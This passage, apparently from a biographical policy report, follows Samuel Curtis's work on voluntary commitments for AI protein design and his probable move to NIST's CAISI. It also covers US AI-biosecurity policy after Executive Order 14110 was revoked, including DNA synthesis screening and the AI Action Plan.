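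Curtis finished the fellowship by co-hosting a workshop in Washington on 10 January 2025 to put into practice voluntary commitments on AI for protein design. He had helped draft the commitments, and 186 people had signed them by that April. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), with Curtis as third author, sets out the recommended actions.

Rivera's EBRC paper of September 2025 lists a Samuel Curtis among ten people thanked for informal interviews. He is almost certainly the same man, because Rivera had just written the workshop report with Curtis, and Bryce Johnson, who signed the NIST comment, is also on the list. The paper doesn't attribute any particular opinion to Curtis, so he may or may not share the doubts it raises about controlled access.

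### Policy after the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ten days after the workshop. This ended the reporting threshold, and no known federal rule has replaced it. The NAIRR pilot continued.

US policy has since concentrated on DNA orders. Executive Order 14292 called for a revised federal framework for screening them. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 added a way for DNA providers to share data, because a company that sees only its own orders can miss a suspicious pattern. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomes this and suggests that NIST appoint a third party to run the database.

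Screening is still not compulsory for the whole industry. In June 2026, life scientists, AI companies and biotechnology developers asked Congress to make it mandatory, Legis1 reports. Congress has passed no law giving the government broad powers over AI development. One bill, the Engineering Biology Readiness Act, would take the much smaller step of adding the risks of engineering biology to the government's regular biodefence assessment. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that screening against fixed lists won't be enough once novel organisms become relatively easy to design.

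The tools have since improved. In September 2025, scientists reported using AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and said that many of the resulting viruses were viable. Moulange described this to 80,000 Hours as a step change. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper for the British government, Smith, Rose and colleagues, including Moulange, argue that specialist biological tools probably need different measures from large general-purpose models. The 2023 paper started from the same premise.

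### A probable move to CAISI

An online researcher profile lists a Samuel Curtis in Washington as a researcher at CAISI, part of NIST. This is probably the same person, but no known NIST page or dated biography confirms it. The profile gives no degrees or earlier employers to compare with his.

Curtis sent his comment to CAISI in December 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI works on the problem he discussed in that comment. In October 2025, it chose the contractor Signature Science (2025) to help develop tests of what advanced AI models can do in chemistry and biology, under an agreement worth up to $3 million. According to a notice on FreshGovJobs, it has also advertised for a specialist in biological AI models with experience in developing, adapting or evaluating them.

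The institute took its present name in June 2025, so the profile must date from then or later. The date this Samuel Curtis joined and the work he does there are not public.
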